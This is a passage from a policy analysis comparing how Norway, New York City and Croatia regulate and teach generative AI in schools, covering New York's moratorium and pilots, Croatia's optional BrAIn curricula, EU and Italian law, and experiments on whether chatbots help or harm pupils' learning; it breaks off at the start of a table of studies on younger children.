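The coalition is unlikely to settle the question behind the moratorium. The same rule covers all pupils through eighth grade, so the city's schools have no comparison group of these pupils using generative AI normally. The city also lacks a good baseline. Officials admitted they had little hard data on how much AI its 1,600 schools were using, and they declined to release a survey on the subject, Chalkbeat reported. The pilots will produce information about teenagers, but the city itself argues that teenagers differ from younger children. By April the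 coalition should be able to describe how schools coped and what teachers and parents thought. It will have to rely mostly on research from elsewhere for evidence on whether an AI reading tutor helps a seven-year-old.

### Too short and too leaky

Campaigners had asked for longer pauses in two separate calls, which press reports sometimes merge. On 16 April 2026 Fairplay, an American child-advocacy group, called for a five-year pause on all student-facing generative AI from preschool to the end of high school. The call was backed by 120 organisations and 142 experts from the United States and Canada, according to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026). On the same day the AI Moratorium coalition (AIM), a group of New York parents, teachers and advocates, rallied near City Hall for a two-year pause in the city's schools, as Touré reported in *Mamdani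 allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (2026). AIM also signed the five-year call. Gioino wrote that the experts had been calling on Mamdani for a five-year pause, but they addressed their statement to governments and school authorities in general.

Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) gave a much wider range of reasons than Mamdani did, including mental health, teachers' standing as professionals, cheating and the energy that data centres use. The signatories also invoked the precautionary principle, as Norway's ministry did. They wanted independent audits, a register of the products in schools, and proof that any product improves learning without doing pupils' thinking for them.

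Some of the signatories' conditions are reasonable, but a few look impossible to meet. No school product can "demonstrate absolute safety", and no company can guarantee that pupils will never cheat with a program that can write for them. Since the signatories wanted generative AI kept out of schools until products met every condition, their five-year pause could easily become permanent.

Fairplay's *Statement on NYC Public Schools AI Policy* (2026) backed the local demand. In it, campaign director David Monahan called the policy a step in the right direction, but said it was too short and had too many exceptions, and urged the city to extend the pause to two years. AIM welcomed the ban on companion chatbots but called the high-school pilots "dangerous", K-12 Dive reported. Kelly Clancy, a parent who helped write the five-year call, told Gould that the pilots were a "gift" to the technology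 industry and a way to hand teachers' work to AI.

Mamdani responded that one year gives the city time to evaluate the policy, and that the city can extend the moratorium afterwards. But the campaigners have a point about the timetable, because the coalition was still forming in September and must report in April, which gives it about seven months at most.

Samuels replied that the tools in the pilots do not replace teachers. He said that while a teacher works with one small group, the tools can give the other pupils help that a worksheet cannot, and engage them in "productive struggle". At the press conference, he had said that no app, chatbot or algorithm could replicate that struggle for a child. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the pupils' age explains the difference, and a teacher with thirty seventh-graders could make the same argument about small groups.

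Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, the UFT, supported the screen limits but said the AI policy "leaves many questions unanswered". His main question was how the education department will make companies build safeguards into their products. Otherwise, he warned, teachers would have to work out after the fact whether their software was allowed. The city says it will review all its technology, and Samuels told vendors that they must report any AI they add in an update. This requirement puts some of the responsibility on vendors, as Mulgrew wants, but it depends on them disclosing those changes.

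### What pupils might lose

Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the anti-poverty charity Robin Hood, thinks the city has gone too far. In *Statement from Richard R. Buery, Jr. CEO of Robin Hood* (2026), he wrote that some schools were already making limited, closely supervised use of selected tools, with promising results. The moratorium stops that work and prevents the city from learning from it, which is a strong objection to a policy that its makers present as a year of study.

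His examples are less convincing. One is a 15-minute evening lesson for parents to use with their child, written in the parents' own language. The other is immediate feedback to teachers on pupils' reading answers. Adults use both, so a ban on student-facing AI would not obviously end either, although the feedback might come close to breaching the separate ban on AI grading. Buery may have in mind products that combine these functions with a part that pupils use.

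Other supporters of AI education told Gould that the city was depriving children of skills they will need after graduation. This year's eighth-graders face only a short delay because they start high school next autumn. A second-grader would wait until 2033 if the city kept renewing the moratorium. Gioino also cites an open letter in which more than 250 chief executives asked for compulsory computer science and AI education in high schools, which the moratorium does not cover. The letter is a better argument against giving most teenagers only ninety minutes a year. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC and sits on the city's task force, praised the policy but recommended more than an hour a week of access to career tools for high-school pupils.

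Buery also fears that if schools do not teach children to use AI properly, more of them will misuse it at home, especially where the adults have little experience of it. Mamdani and Samuels answer the argument about skills with their high-school programme, but that does not help an eleven-year-old who uses a chatbot on a parent's phone. When a reporter raised cheating at home, Samuels said the city would help teachers respond to it and keep talking to parents.

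## Croatia: optional lessons about AI from the fifth grade

Juraj Bilić, who leads the BrAIn project at CARNET, is concerned with children who already use AI outside school, which New York's policy does not cover. His answer is a course on AI. Its last part, CARNET's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2026; the full title means "Artificial intelligence: from concept to application"), came out on 1 September 2026 and is the curriculum for the third and fourth years of secondary school.

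Poslovni dnevnik's *Više umjetne inteligencije u školama* ("More artificial intelligence in schools") lists the courses at 35 hours a year. The new curriculum sets only 32 for the final year, presumably because that year ends early for the leaving exams. Each hour is a 45-minute lesson, so a group meets about once a week. A pupil who took every course would have 277 lessons over eight years, whereas most high-school pupils in New York get two lessons a year.

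No Croatian pupil has taken the whole series yet. The 2024/25 trial covered only grades 7 and 8 and the second and third years of secondary school, according to Dobrić. CARNET added grades 5 and 6 in September 2025, then moved the existing secondary course down a year, which left room for a new course in the last two years. Schools can join until BrAIn ends on 1 September 2029, but a child who began the series in fifth grade in autumn 2025 won't leave secondary school until 2033.

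### From robot vacuum cleaners to model cards

The youngest pupils begin with AI they already know. Bug.hr's *Kurikuli o umjetnoj inteligenciji dostupni od 5. razreda osnovne do kraja srednje* mentions recommendations on YouTube and TikTok, and AI in video games. CARNET's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2025), the curriculum for grades 5 and 6, adds robot vacuum cleaners, automatic subtitles and camera filters. Pupils learn what an algorithm and a prompt are, and can keep a diary of how they use AI. TikTok's own minimum age is 13, so using it as a familiar example for eleven-year-olds assumes that the limit doesn't keep them off the app.

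The other half of the course deals with responsible use. Fifth-graders compare an AI-generated text with their textbook, learn why they should not type personal data into a chatbot, and might debate whether pupils may let AI tools do their homework. By sixth grade they look for stereotypes in generated content, learn to spot phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) and practise citing AI in their work.

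Secondary pupils study in more detail how models work, how training data affect the results and where bias comes from. The third-year topics include retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up documents before it answers, and "agentic misalignment", in which an AI system that acts on its own pursues a goal its users did not intend. Pupils also write model cards, short documents on what a model is for, how it works and where it fails.

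In the fourth year, pupils can train a model on real data and then on artificial data and compare the two, or look into how much energy and water data centres use. Most of the practical lessons on protecting themselves are also taught this year. Pupils learn to check a tool's security before they use it, to stop a company from training its models on their data, and to limit the damage after identity theft. They practise checking whether claims are true with reverse image searches and "lateral reading", which means leaving a website to see what others report about it. They also draft rules for their school, including a procedure for incidents involving AI.

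CARNET advises teachers of the two oldest years to assess how a pupil used AI, how they checked the output and what they contributed, as well as the finished work. This is more practical than treating any use of AI as cheating, as some schools elsewhere do, but it relies on pupils to disclose honestly what they did.

All this is far too much for one lesson a week, and CARNET doesn't expect teachers to cover it all. Teachers choose the topics, the order and the depth, and in April CARNET called the curricula "neither an obligation nor a limitation". A teacher of German and a teacher of computing can therefore both teach the course well, but two pupils who complete it may have learned quite different things.

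### A sixth-grade lesson with fruit and vegetables

One sixth-grade outcome, A.6.2, is that pupils recognise why data matter in AI tools. They should be able to give examples of where data are collected, match types of data (text, images, numbers and sound) to their uses, describe how the amount and quality of data affect a tool, and explain how AI "learns" from data.

CARNET suggests that pupils collect pictures of fruit and vegetables and use them to train an image-recognition program. The curriculum describes the exercise in a single line, but it also recommends free programs such as Google's Teachable Machine. With one of these, pupils could photograph apples and peppers, sort the pictures into two groups and label them. The program would adjust itself until it could separate the groups by patterns in the pictures. Pupils would then give it a new photograph and see which label it assigns.

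Next the pupils prepare a good set of data and a bad one. If the bad set contains only red apples and green peppers, the program can separate the groups by colour alone, and it will probably label a green apple as a pepper. Once the pupils add green apples and red peppers, the program has to use shape or texture instead. They can also draw a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) and compare rules that a person wrote with patterns that a program found.

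A twelve-year-old who has done this exercise has seen poor data produce a wrong answer. That makes it easier to understand why a face-recognition system may fail on people missing from its training pictures. The exercise explains less about chatbots, which can invent things such as book titles, because its program only sorts photographs. The program also isn't generative AI, so a teacher in Norway or New York could run the same lesson without violating either policy.

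### How far pupils use generative tools

Other parts of the Croatian course would conflict with both Norway's restrictions and New York City's ban, because pupils use generative tools themselves from fifth grade, at first with prompts prepared for them.

| Year | What pupils do with the tools |
|---|---|
| Fifth grade | Enter ready-made prompts, choose among tools the teacher offers, and write simple "if–then" prompts, all with the teacher's help |
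| Sixth grade | Change the keywords or topic of ready-made prompts, and use familiar tools on their own to make content |
| Secondary, third year | Compare work they did alone with work they did with AI, and design a digital solution to a problem around them |
| Secondary, fourth year | Improve their own prompts, choose tools to suit the task, and adapt study materials with AI |

Croatia's AI literacy lessons don't clearly separate studying AI from using it for schoolwork. Sixth-graders are supposed to use AI tools to solve "concrete educational tasks" and then judge whether the result was useful and correct. That is close to what Norway's government wants children of this age to avoid. The recommended tools for grades 5 and 6 include Photomath, an app that solves maths problems from a photograph. A teacher could use it to show pupils how to check a solution, but pupils could also use it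 at home to do their homework.

CARNET addresses the worry about skipped steps mainly with older pupils. In the third year of secondary school, pupils assess how AI affects their own reasoning, learning and creativity. This is a good question for seventeen-year-olds, but it is hard to answer by introspection, because noticing that an essay reads better with AI is much easier than noticing what they would have learned by writing it alone.

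The curriculum for grades 5 and 6 sets no single minimum age for generative tools. Of the 19 tools it lists, three have a note about age. Mizou and School AI, which let pupils talk to a chatbot that the teacher has set up, require consent from a teacher or the school for pupils under 16. Children under 13 are asked to register beforehand for Flint, a tutoring tool. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has no such note, although GitHub requires users to be at least 13 and fifth-graders are about 11. The sixth-grade curriculum includes lessons on parental consent, age limits and terms of use, but it does not require every family to sign a consent form before the course starts.

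In April 2026 CARNET published a separate overview of tools with notes on their use, which teachers in the trial had needed. CARNET said that listing a tool was not an official endorsement, so teachers have to read each product's terms and privacy settings themselves. That is a lot to expect of someone who teaches the course once a week.

*Umjetna inteligencija u obrazovanju* ("Artificial intelligence in education"), a 2024 handbook for teachers from the Agency for Electronic Media and UNICEF, recommends part of one chapter for direct work with children, but only those over 13 and supervised by a teacher. CARNET cites the handbook in its later curriculum for eleven-year-olds, who are below that minimum age.

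Schools may also offer the activity in the first four grades, according to CARNET's *Pitanja i odgovori korisnika vezano za javni poziv za sudjelovanje u projektu* (2025), a set of answers to schools' questions about joining BrAIn. For pupils too young to use the tools, CARNET suggested a shorter version in which the teacher demonstrates them and the class concentrates on responsible use. That version would suit Norway's plan for ten-year-olds quite well.

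### Who teaches the courses

CARNET recommends that computing teachers lead the activity but accepts any teacher, school counsellor or other specialist. At OŠ Vidici, a primary school in Šibenik, one of the two leaders is an art teacher. The school began with grades 7 and 8 and added grades 5 and 6 a year later (OŠ Vidici, *Umjetna inteligencija*, 2026).

Staff who taught the trial had to attend at least one training session. CARNET ran six, on subjects including the history of AI, classroom tools and how to make teaching materials. Only one was mainly about ethics. A teacher could therefore meet the requirement by learning how AI can save time on administration, and still be poorly prepared to explain bias to twelve-year-olds. Norway's rule that lower secondary teachers need "sufficient competence" first is stricter as written, but the Directorate has not yet defined the term.

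More training is available to teachers who want it. CARNET's *Teachers for Teachers* (2025) describes a webinar series in which teachers already giving the course exchange examples, and CARNET's *Guidelines for introducing artificial intelligence into the educational environment* is part of an online course for school staff. Learning from colleagues is probably the most useful of these for an art teacher planning a class, but it helps less in a school where nobody else has tried the course.

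The trial also served as the evaluation. CARNET calls it action research, a method in which teachers study their own practice and change it as they go, and CARNET rewrote the learning outcomes and content on their advice. This is a sensible way to improve a course, but the teachers were volunteers, and their recommendations cannot show whether pupils came to understand AI better than classmates who did not attend. CARNET would have to test both groups before and after the course to find out.

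### One in eight primary schools

In 2025/26, the voluntary scheme's second year, 121 primary and 84 secondary schools taught the courses, Poslovni dnevnik reported. That is about 13% of Croatia's roughly 900 primary schools, not counting small branch schools, and about 20% of its just over 400 secondary schools.

The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform gives a higher figure, 240 schools with 370 educators. That count may include schools that joined later, or staff who take part in BrAIn without teaching the course, which CARNET allows.

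The share of pupils taking the course is probably much smaller than the share of schools offering it. The course is optional for pupils at participating schools, and CARNET sets no minimum group size. If each of the 370 educators taught one group of 15, about 5,500 pupils would take part, or around 2% of the roughly 300,000 in the eligible grades. The group size is a guess, but doubling it would raise the share to only about 4%.

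The 35 hours are not guaranteed either. CARNET told schools they could shorten the course, teach selected parts or include it in other subjects. Joining commits the school, rather than the teacher who signed up, to two years of teaching, so if the only willing teacher leaves, the head has to find another.

### Guidelines for ordinary lessons

Most Croatian pupils will therefore encounter AI in ordinary lessons, if they encounter it at school at all. CARNET wrote guidelines for these lessons with the Croatian Catholic University and a commission on the ethical use of digital technology. Cedefop dates the guidelines to February 2026, and CARNET announced them on 22 April in *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education Published* (2026). They cover primary and secondary schools, including vocational ones, and draw on research from the 2024/25 pilot and on international policy.

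The guidelines identify four main benefits. AI can adapt learning to the pupil, take over some of a teacher's administrative work, improve access for pupils with disabilities, and analyse data on pupils' progress to give early warning of problems. The risks they list include opaque decisions and the collection of large amounts of personal data. As a general response, CARNET says people must keep overseeing the tools. It plans to update the guidelines regularly as a "living document".

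Early warning deserves more caution than the other three. The software only flags pupils as likely to fail, but a busy teacher may treat the flag as a decision. Croatia is building its own tool in this area, since BrAIn includes a system that makes personalised learning recommendations. Fifth-graders who learn to question YouTube's recommendations may later be able to apply that skill to their school's software.

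CARNET also describes the guidelines as the basis for teaching the AI courses, so the two overlap. CARNET (2026) based a separate set of BrAIn recommendations, also from February, on a 2024/25 study of digital technology and children's well-being in which pupils, parents and school staff took part. In that set, CARNET (2026) advises teachers to ask colleagues which AI tools they use and to share difficulties as well as successes.

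### What Croatia still leaves to chance

"Children and young people already use artificial intelligence," Bilić told the press when CARNET completed the series, and he said education about it therefore could not be left to chance. He wants pupils to learn how to operate the tools, but also to think critically about the results, recognise risks and protect themselves and their data. He also hoped that as many schools and teachers as possible would take the opportunity.

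The first part of Bilić's case is convincing. A rule about school software does not help a child judge a chatbot's answer at home, and someone has to teach that skill. But that does not mean eleven-year-olds need to use generative tools in class. Teachers could cover much of what Bilić wants children to learn, such as how to protect their data, without these tools.

His last remark points to the main weakness of the Croatian scheme. Whether a child gets the course still depends largely on chance, because a teacher at the school must volunteer, the head must agree and the child must sign up. Pupils who choose an extra class on AI are also likely to be those already interested in it, while those who copy chatbot answers without checking them may never attend. Taken to its conclusion, Bilić's argument would support compulsory lessons, but CARNET has no power to impose them.

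Bug.hr and Poslovni dnevnik both based their coverage of the launch largely on CARNET's announcement and the same quotation from Bilić. Teachers' practical doubts are easier to see in the questions CARNET answered in September 2025. Teachers asked who would pay for the teaching, and CARNET replied that the project budget contained no money for it. They also asked about equipment, but BrAIn provides none and doesn't buy licences for classroom tools, although CARNET had offered school staff Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ministry rules and the school's head determine whether the lessons count towards a teacher's weekly hours, and CARNET gives no points towards promotion.

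The budget of nearly 16 million euros also pays for research, cybersecurity and the recommendation system, while the weekly lesson depends on existing staff and computers and on free software. The tools on the list for grades 5 and 6 were free in August 2025, but their makers can start charging at any time. Schools without good equipment or a keen teacher are less likely to join, so the scheme could widen the differences between pupils that it ought to reduce.

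Mamdani would probably also object to the role companies played. Nine people wrote the curriculum for grades 5 and 6, including the co-founder of a technology company and an editor at a textbook publisher, and one of the advisers came from CroAI, an association of Croatian AI companies. However, six of the nine worked in schools, and the curriculum has pupils look for errors, bias and manipulation in the industry's products.

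CARNET published the curricula under a Creative Commons licence, so teachers can keep using them after European funding ends in 2029. Teacher training and updates to the curricula are less secure. AI changes so fast that a course last updated in 2029 would be badly out of date by 2033, when the first students to start in fifth grade finish it.

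## What the three policies mean for the same pupil

Norway, New York and Croatia all set their policies by grade, but children of the same age can be in different grades, so this section follows the same two children through each system. A girl born in June 2014 was 12 when the 2026–27 school year began. She is in seventh grade in Norway and New York but in sixth in Croatia, where children born after March start school a year later. Her brother, born in June 2011, is 15. He is in the last year of lower secondary school in Norway, the second year of high school in New York and the first year of secondary school in Croatia.

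Suppose that each has to write an essay in class about a novel and would like to use a chatbot.

### The 12-year-old

In Norway, the girl should normally write the essay without AI. But this is a recommendation, and her municipality decides whether to follow it, so her school may forbid AI while one in a neighbouring town allows it, without either breaking the law. Even if her municipality follows the recommendation, she could be allowed to use AI from August 2027, when she starts eighth grade.

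In New York the pupil may not use AI in school, and neither her teacher nor her principal can make an exception. Samuels also requires outside organisations that teach in school buildings during school hours to follow the AI policy, but after-school programmes will only receive guidance in line with it.

In Croatia, whether the girl can use a chatbot in class depends on her school and then on her teacher, because no national rule keeps chatbots out of ordinary lessons. CARNET's guidelines, as Cedefop summarises them, advise teachers to use AI only where it clearly adds educational value, for example to give feedback or practice in basic skills. That would more easily justify a chatbot that comments on her paragraphs than one that writes them. BrAIn's *Kako primjenjivati digitalnu tehnologiju u obrazovanju za dobrobit djece i mladih* (2026) ("How to use digital technology in education for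 the well-being of children and young people") assumes that most schools already have some rules on AI. It advises teachers to explain those rules to pupils, to press for rules where none exist, and to let the people who must follow them help write them. Pupils should also disclose any use of AI in their schoolwork. The girl is too young for ChatGPT, because OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13, so her teacher would need a tool made for schools.

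None of the three systems guarantees that she will learn how a chatbot works. In Norway, Udir noted in 2024 that social studies in grades 3 and 4 covers privacy, sharing information and good judgement online. She has therefore probably learned to be careful with her friends' photos, but whether she learns how a chatbot produces a sentence depends on her teachers. It also depends on her teachers in New York. They could probably demonstrate a chatbot on the classroom's smart board, since the moratorium covers AI that pupils use and the screen limits allow teacher-led use of computers. But Samuels permits teachers to use AI for planning and operational tasks and does not mention demonstrations, so a cautious teacher might avoid them.

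In Croatia the pupil could have 35 lessons on AI this year, but only if her school is among the roughly one in eight primary schools that offer the course and she chooses to take it. Otherwise she is in much the same position as she would be in Norway or New York.

Now suppose she has dyslexia and writes better by dictating to a speech-to-text program. New York gives her the strongest protection, although its ban is the strictest. If the program is in her special education or disability plan, the law requires the city to provide it, regardless of the AI policy and screen limits.

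In Norway she should fall under the exception for pupils with strong reasons to use AI. Norwegian law also gives pupils who need it a right to individually adapted teaching, but not to a particular program. Croatia has no ban, so she needs no exemption there. CARNET's guidelines recommend speech-to-text for inclusion, and BrAIn advises teachers to consult the school's specialists and the child's parents about assistive technology, but neither entitles her to it.

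In Norway, Croatia and New York City, dyslexia is a good reason to let the pupil use a dictation program, which writes down what she composes. It would not obviously justify letting her use a chatbot, which can compose the essay for her, in any of the three.

### The 15-year-old

Her brother can use a chatbot for his essay in Norway if his school judges his teachers competent enough. He will have almost finished lower secondary school by the Directorate's deadline for describing what teachers need to know.

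In New York he probably can't use one. The exception closest to his essay is the Quill pilot. His school would have to apply, the city would have to approve the application, and his English class would have to be among the few that take part. If his maths class is already in the Edia pilot, he cannot join Quill as well. The NYC Mayor's Office says the 50,000 pilot places are for pupils in general education classes, so a boy in a separate special education class may not qualify. He would still have any assistive technology in his plan.

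In Croatia his school and teacher decide, as they do for his sister, though he is old enough for more of the tools.

The position is almost reversed for learning about AI. New York guarantees him two 45-minute lessons this year. In Norway, pupils in grades 8 to 10 should get training along with access, so a school that isn't ready to give access may also put off the training. Norwegian lessons at his level do cover how digital media change language and how to choose digital sources, according to Udir. A teacher could easily bring chatbots into either topic. In Croatia, he can take the first of four yearly AI courses if his school, general or vocational, is among the roughly one in five that offer them.

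### The policies side by side

| | Norway | New York City | Croatia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages covered | About 6 to 19, in three steps | About 2 to 18, with the moratorium up to about 14 | Guidelines for all pupils; courses from about 11 to 19 |
| Use of AI at 12 | Advised against; **municipality** decides | No | **School** and **teacher** decide |
| Use of AI at 15 | Gradual and cautious; **school** judges whether teachers are ready | No, except in pilots and career programmes | **School** and **teacher** decide |
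| Study of AI at 12 | No fixed lessons; depends on **teacher** | No fixed lessons; depends on **teacher** | 35 optional lessons a year, if the **school** offers them |
| Study of AI at 15 | Training before use; amount depends on **school** | Two compulsory 45-minute lessons a year | 35 optional lessons a year, if the **school** offers them |
| Disability | Access for "strong reasons" | Tools in the pupil's plan are a legal right | No ban to be exempt from; **school** advises on tools |
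| Legal force | Recommendation | Binding on the city's schools | Advice and voluntary courses |
| Duration | No end date; advice on changes due by 31 March 2027 | The 2026–27 school year, unless extended | Guidelines have no end date; project ends on 1 September 2029 |
| Conditions on teachers | "Sufficient competence" before pupils in grades 8–10 get access | Trained teacher supervises pilots; no AI grading | Any teacher may lead the course; final grades stay with the teacher |

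All three authorities want the 15-year-old to learn about AI, but only Croatia has written AI lessons for pupils his sister's age, and only Croatia expects them to try generative tools.

Croatia offers by far the most teaching about AI, and pupils who take part there get more hours of it than pupils in New York. But a 15-year-old in New York is more likely to have a lesson about AI this year than one in Croatia, because only New York's lessons are compulsory.

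A policy's legal force affects pupils as much as its content does. In New York City, a 12-year-old's grade is almost enough to tell what she may do with AI. In Norway and Croatia, it also depends on her municipality or school. A Norwegian municipality that ignores the recommendations could be more permissive than a Croatian school with strict rules of its own.

A Croatian school could also offer the AI course but restrict chatbots in ordinary lessons. Pupils who volunteer for the course might write prompts with a teacher one afternoon, while all pupils write their essays by hand. This is allowed under CARNET's guidelines, which say AI use should have a clear educational reason, because a school may decide that there is rarely such a reason to use it for essays.

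### Why European law leaves the choice open

Once the girl hands in her essay, her teacher might want to mark it with AI. New York forbids this, and the steps in Norway's recommendations don't cover it. BrAIn includes grading among the tasks AI can help Croatian teachers with, although CARNET's guidelines leave the final mark to the teacher. The European Union's AI Act is much more relevant to this marking tool than to the girl's chatbot.

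The high-risk uses in education listed in Annex III of the Act include assessing what level of education suits a pupil, admissions, evaluating learning and monitoring exams. Whether a system is covered depends on the purpose its company intends for it. A general chatbot that a pupil opens to draft an essay is outside the list, but a reading tutor could be on it if it also evaluates pupils' progress and uses the result to steer their learning. The personalised recommendation system that CARNET is developing is therefore more likely to be on the list than ChatGPT. Lahiri and The Next Web distinguish between AI used on pupils and AI used by them. That distinction works for admissions software and homework chatbots but is too simple for tutoring programs that pupils use and that also evaluate them.

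Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Schools that use them will have to put competent staff in charge of that oversight. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, a month before the Croatian school year begins. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The Next Web reported.

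Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI that infers pupils' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Next Web was therefore wrong to call AI literacy the only EU-wide duty already binding. A Croatian school may not use a camera system to detect which pupils are bored, whatever its own rules on chatbots.

The literacy duty in Article 4 concerns staff training. If the girl's school marks essays with AI, the duty covers her teacher but gives her no right to a lesson about AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty with a provision under which governments and the Commission would only encourage such training. Lahiri still described the original duty as binding in September 2026. Neither version requires schools to teach pupils about AI.

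The Act has no rule on pupils' chatbots partly because the EU treaties leave the content of teaching and the organisation of schools to member states. Both news reports treated the missing rule as a gap, but the EU could not simply order every seventh-grade teacher to put chatbots away. It can give advice that does not bind schools, as in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026), a revised edition for educators. It can also regulate chatbots as products, for example by requiring companies to protect children who use them. The Act does have a gap in product regulation, but filling it would not decide how children should write essays.

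The Act applies directly in Croatia because Croatia is an EU member. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. An EU law of this kind binds Norway only after the EEA countries and the EU have added it to the EEA Agreement and Norway has put it into national law. The Norwegian government sent out a draft law for this purpose in June 2025. The Act's dates for Croatia therefore do not automatically apply in Norway, and the June 2026 recommendations did not depend on the Act.

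Lahiri blurred this difference by calling Italy's rule a second model for regulating AI in classrooms "now in force within the EU", which wrongly implies that the first model, Norway's, is also in force there. Denmark would be a better example of a member state using its freedom, because it did not have to wait for the EU before issuing the November 2026 guidelines that Jyllands-Posten reported.

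### Italy's rule on parental consent

Italy chose a third kind of rule. Under Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI. Those aged 14 to 17 can themselves consent to the use of their personal data, provided the information they receive is easy to find and understand.

In Italy, the 12-year-old would need a parent's permission to use a chatbot, but her brother would not. The law applies at home as well as at school, so it covers evening homework, which Norway's recommendations and New York's moratorium do not. Lahiri's description of the law as classroom regulation is therefore too narrow.

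Even when parents consent, the teacher still has to judge whether a chatbot is a good way to write an essay. A parent may agree because the app seems harmless, or refuse because of what it does with personal data, without considering what the child would learn from writing the essay alone. If some families refuse, the teacher also has to plan a version of the lesson without the chatbot.

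## Does using generative AI help or harm children's learning?

Researchers can partly answer whether using a chatbot helps or harms learning for teenagers and university students. They know much less about eleven- and twelve-year-olds, and almost nothing about younger children.

### How one tool could do both

The main argument for letting children use generative AI is that it can give them individual explanation and feedback, which schools have long known help, without the expense of human tutors. Suppose a seventh-grader adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops and the bottoms, and gets 2/5. A tutor could point out that 2/5 is less than the half she started with, and let her try again. A teacher with 28 other pupils may not notice the mistake until the worksheets come in. A chatbot can respond immediately and explain the point again in different words if she asks.

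But if the pupil types in the problem, the same chatbot will give her the answer, 5/6. Her worksheet is then correct, but she hasn't practised finding a common denominator, which is the skill the worksheet was for. Microsoft sells these tools, yet its review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) warns that AI can hold back analysis and reasoning if pupils use it to bypass the struggle of acquiring a skill. Ying Xu, who studies AI and learning at Harvard, told Children and Screens, an organisation concerned with digital media and child development, that some pupils may hand over part of their thinking to a chatbot if it is always available in class.

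Both accounts could easily be true of the same pupil in one evening. Experiments can usefully test which effect is larger for a given tool, task and age.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in PNAS in 2025, reports the best-known experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils practised problems and then sat an exam without help.

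The researchers compared three groups. One practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, and another with GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had input from teachers and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the control group had only textbooks and other ordinary materials.

| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with control | Exam score, compared with control |
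|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (plain chatbot) | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 127% more | No difference |

The figures come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The two scores can diverge because the practice score measures what a pupil and a chatbot can do together, while the exam score measures what the pupil can do alone. If the chatbot supplies the answers, the practice score rises, but the pupil gets less of the practice that would have raised the exam score. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests in its abstract that pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch".

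GPT Tutor's safeguards removed nearly all the harm, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than the control group, even though they had solved more than twice as many practice problems. A school that judged the tool by practice scores would have overestimated how much it helped pupils learn.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI can also improve students' scores both with the tool and without it. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technology and write an essay on it, and let about half of them use AI. The students with access did better on a test without AI immediately afterwards and were still somewhat ahead a week later, though the later difference was less certain. Most of those who used the chatbot asked it to explain things. The few who mainly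 had it write for them handed in much better essays than the control group, but wrote slightly worse ones a week later without it. That last comparison involves only about seven students, who chose how to use the tool, so it illustrates how having AI do the writing might harm learning but doesn't prove that it does.

The undergraduates also had a fixed amount of time. A pupil doing homework can finish early, so the loss of practice could be greater at home than in this experiment.

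### A gain in Nigeria, and how large it was

The most encouraging early trial with school pupils was in Edo State, Nigeria, in 2024. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a 2025 World Bank paper by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, evaluated six weeks of after-school English lessons for pupils in the first year of senior secondary school, typically about 15 years old. Teachers led about 800 pupils through sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then based on GPT-4, according to Vota (2025).

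De Simone and colleagues found a gain of 0.23 standard deviations in English. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, and researchers use it to compare tests with different scales. On a test with an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of pupils score between 50 and 70. A gain of 0.23 standard deviations would be 2.3 points, which would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to about 59th from the bottom.

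Few things that schools try produce a larger gain than that. Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations across hundreds of randomised trials in education, and 0.29 for structured tutoring by people. They convert the 17% loss in the Turkish exam to about 0.19 standard deviations, so the harm there was similar in size to the gain in Nigeria.

In the Nigerian trial, the comparison pupils did not attend the after-school sessions, so the AI group had extra English lessons and a teacher as well as a chatbot. The trial shows that the whole programme worked, but not how much Copilot added to it. The often-quoted higher figure of 0.31 is for a test that also covered AI and digital skills, and the comparison pupils had no after-school sessions in which to learn them.

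A British trial separated the effect of AI from that of tutoring by comparing human tutors with supervised AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. Some chatted with human maths tutors. For others, Google's AI drafted the messages and a human tutor checked each one before the pupil saw it. The tutors sent about three-quarters of the drafts with at most a character or two changed, and these pupils did at least as well as those with human tutors. The trial is good evidence that AI can write competent tutoring messages. It is weaker evidence about children using the software alone, because an expert read every message first. Google was also testing its own product.

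### Six studies with pupils under 13

Most of the trials described so far involved pupils older than those Norway and New York want to keep away from generative AI. The best guide to research on younger children is a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University. They found 52 papers with strong causal evidence on AI in education, up from 20 in their March review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. In 42 of the papers, pupils or students used the AI themselves, and many of those 42 involved university students.

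Only six of the 42 included school grades in which children are normally under 13 for at least part of the year.

| What pupils used | Who took part | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
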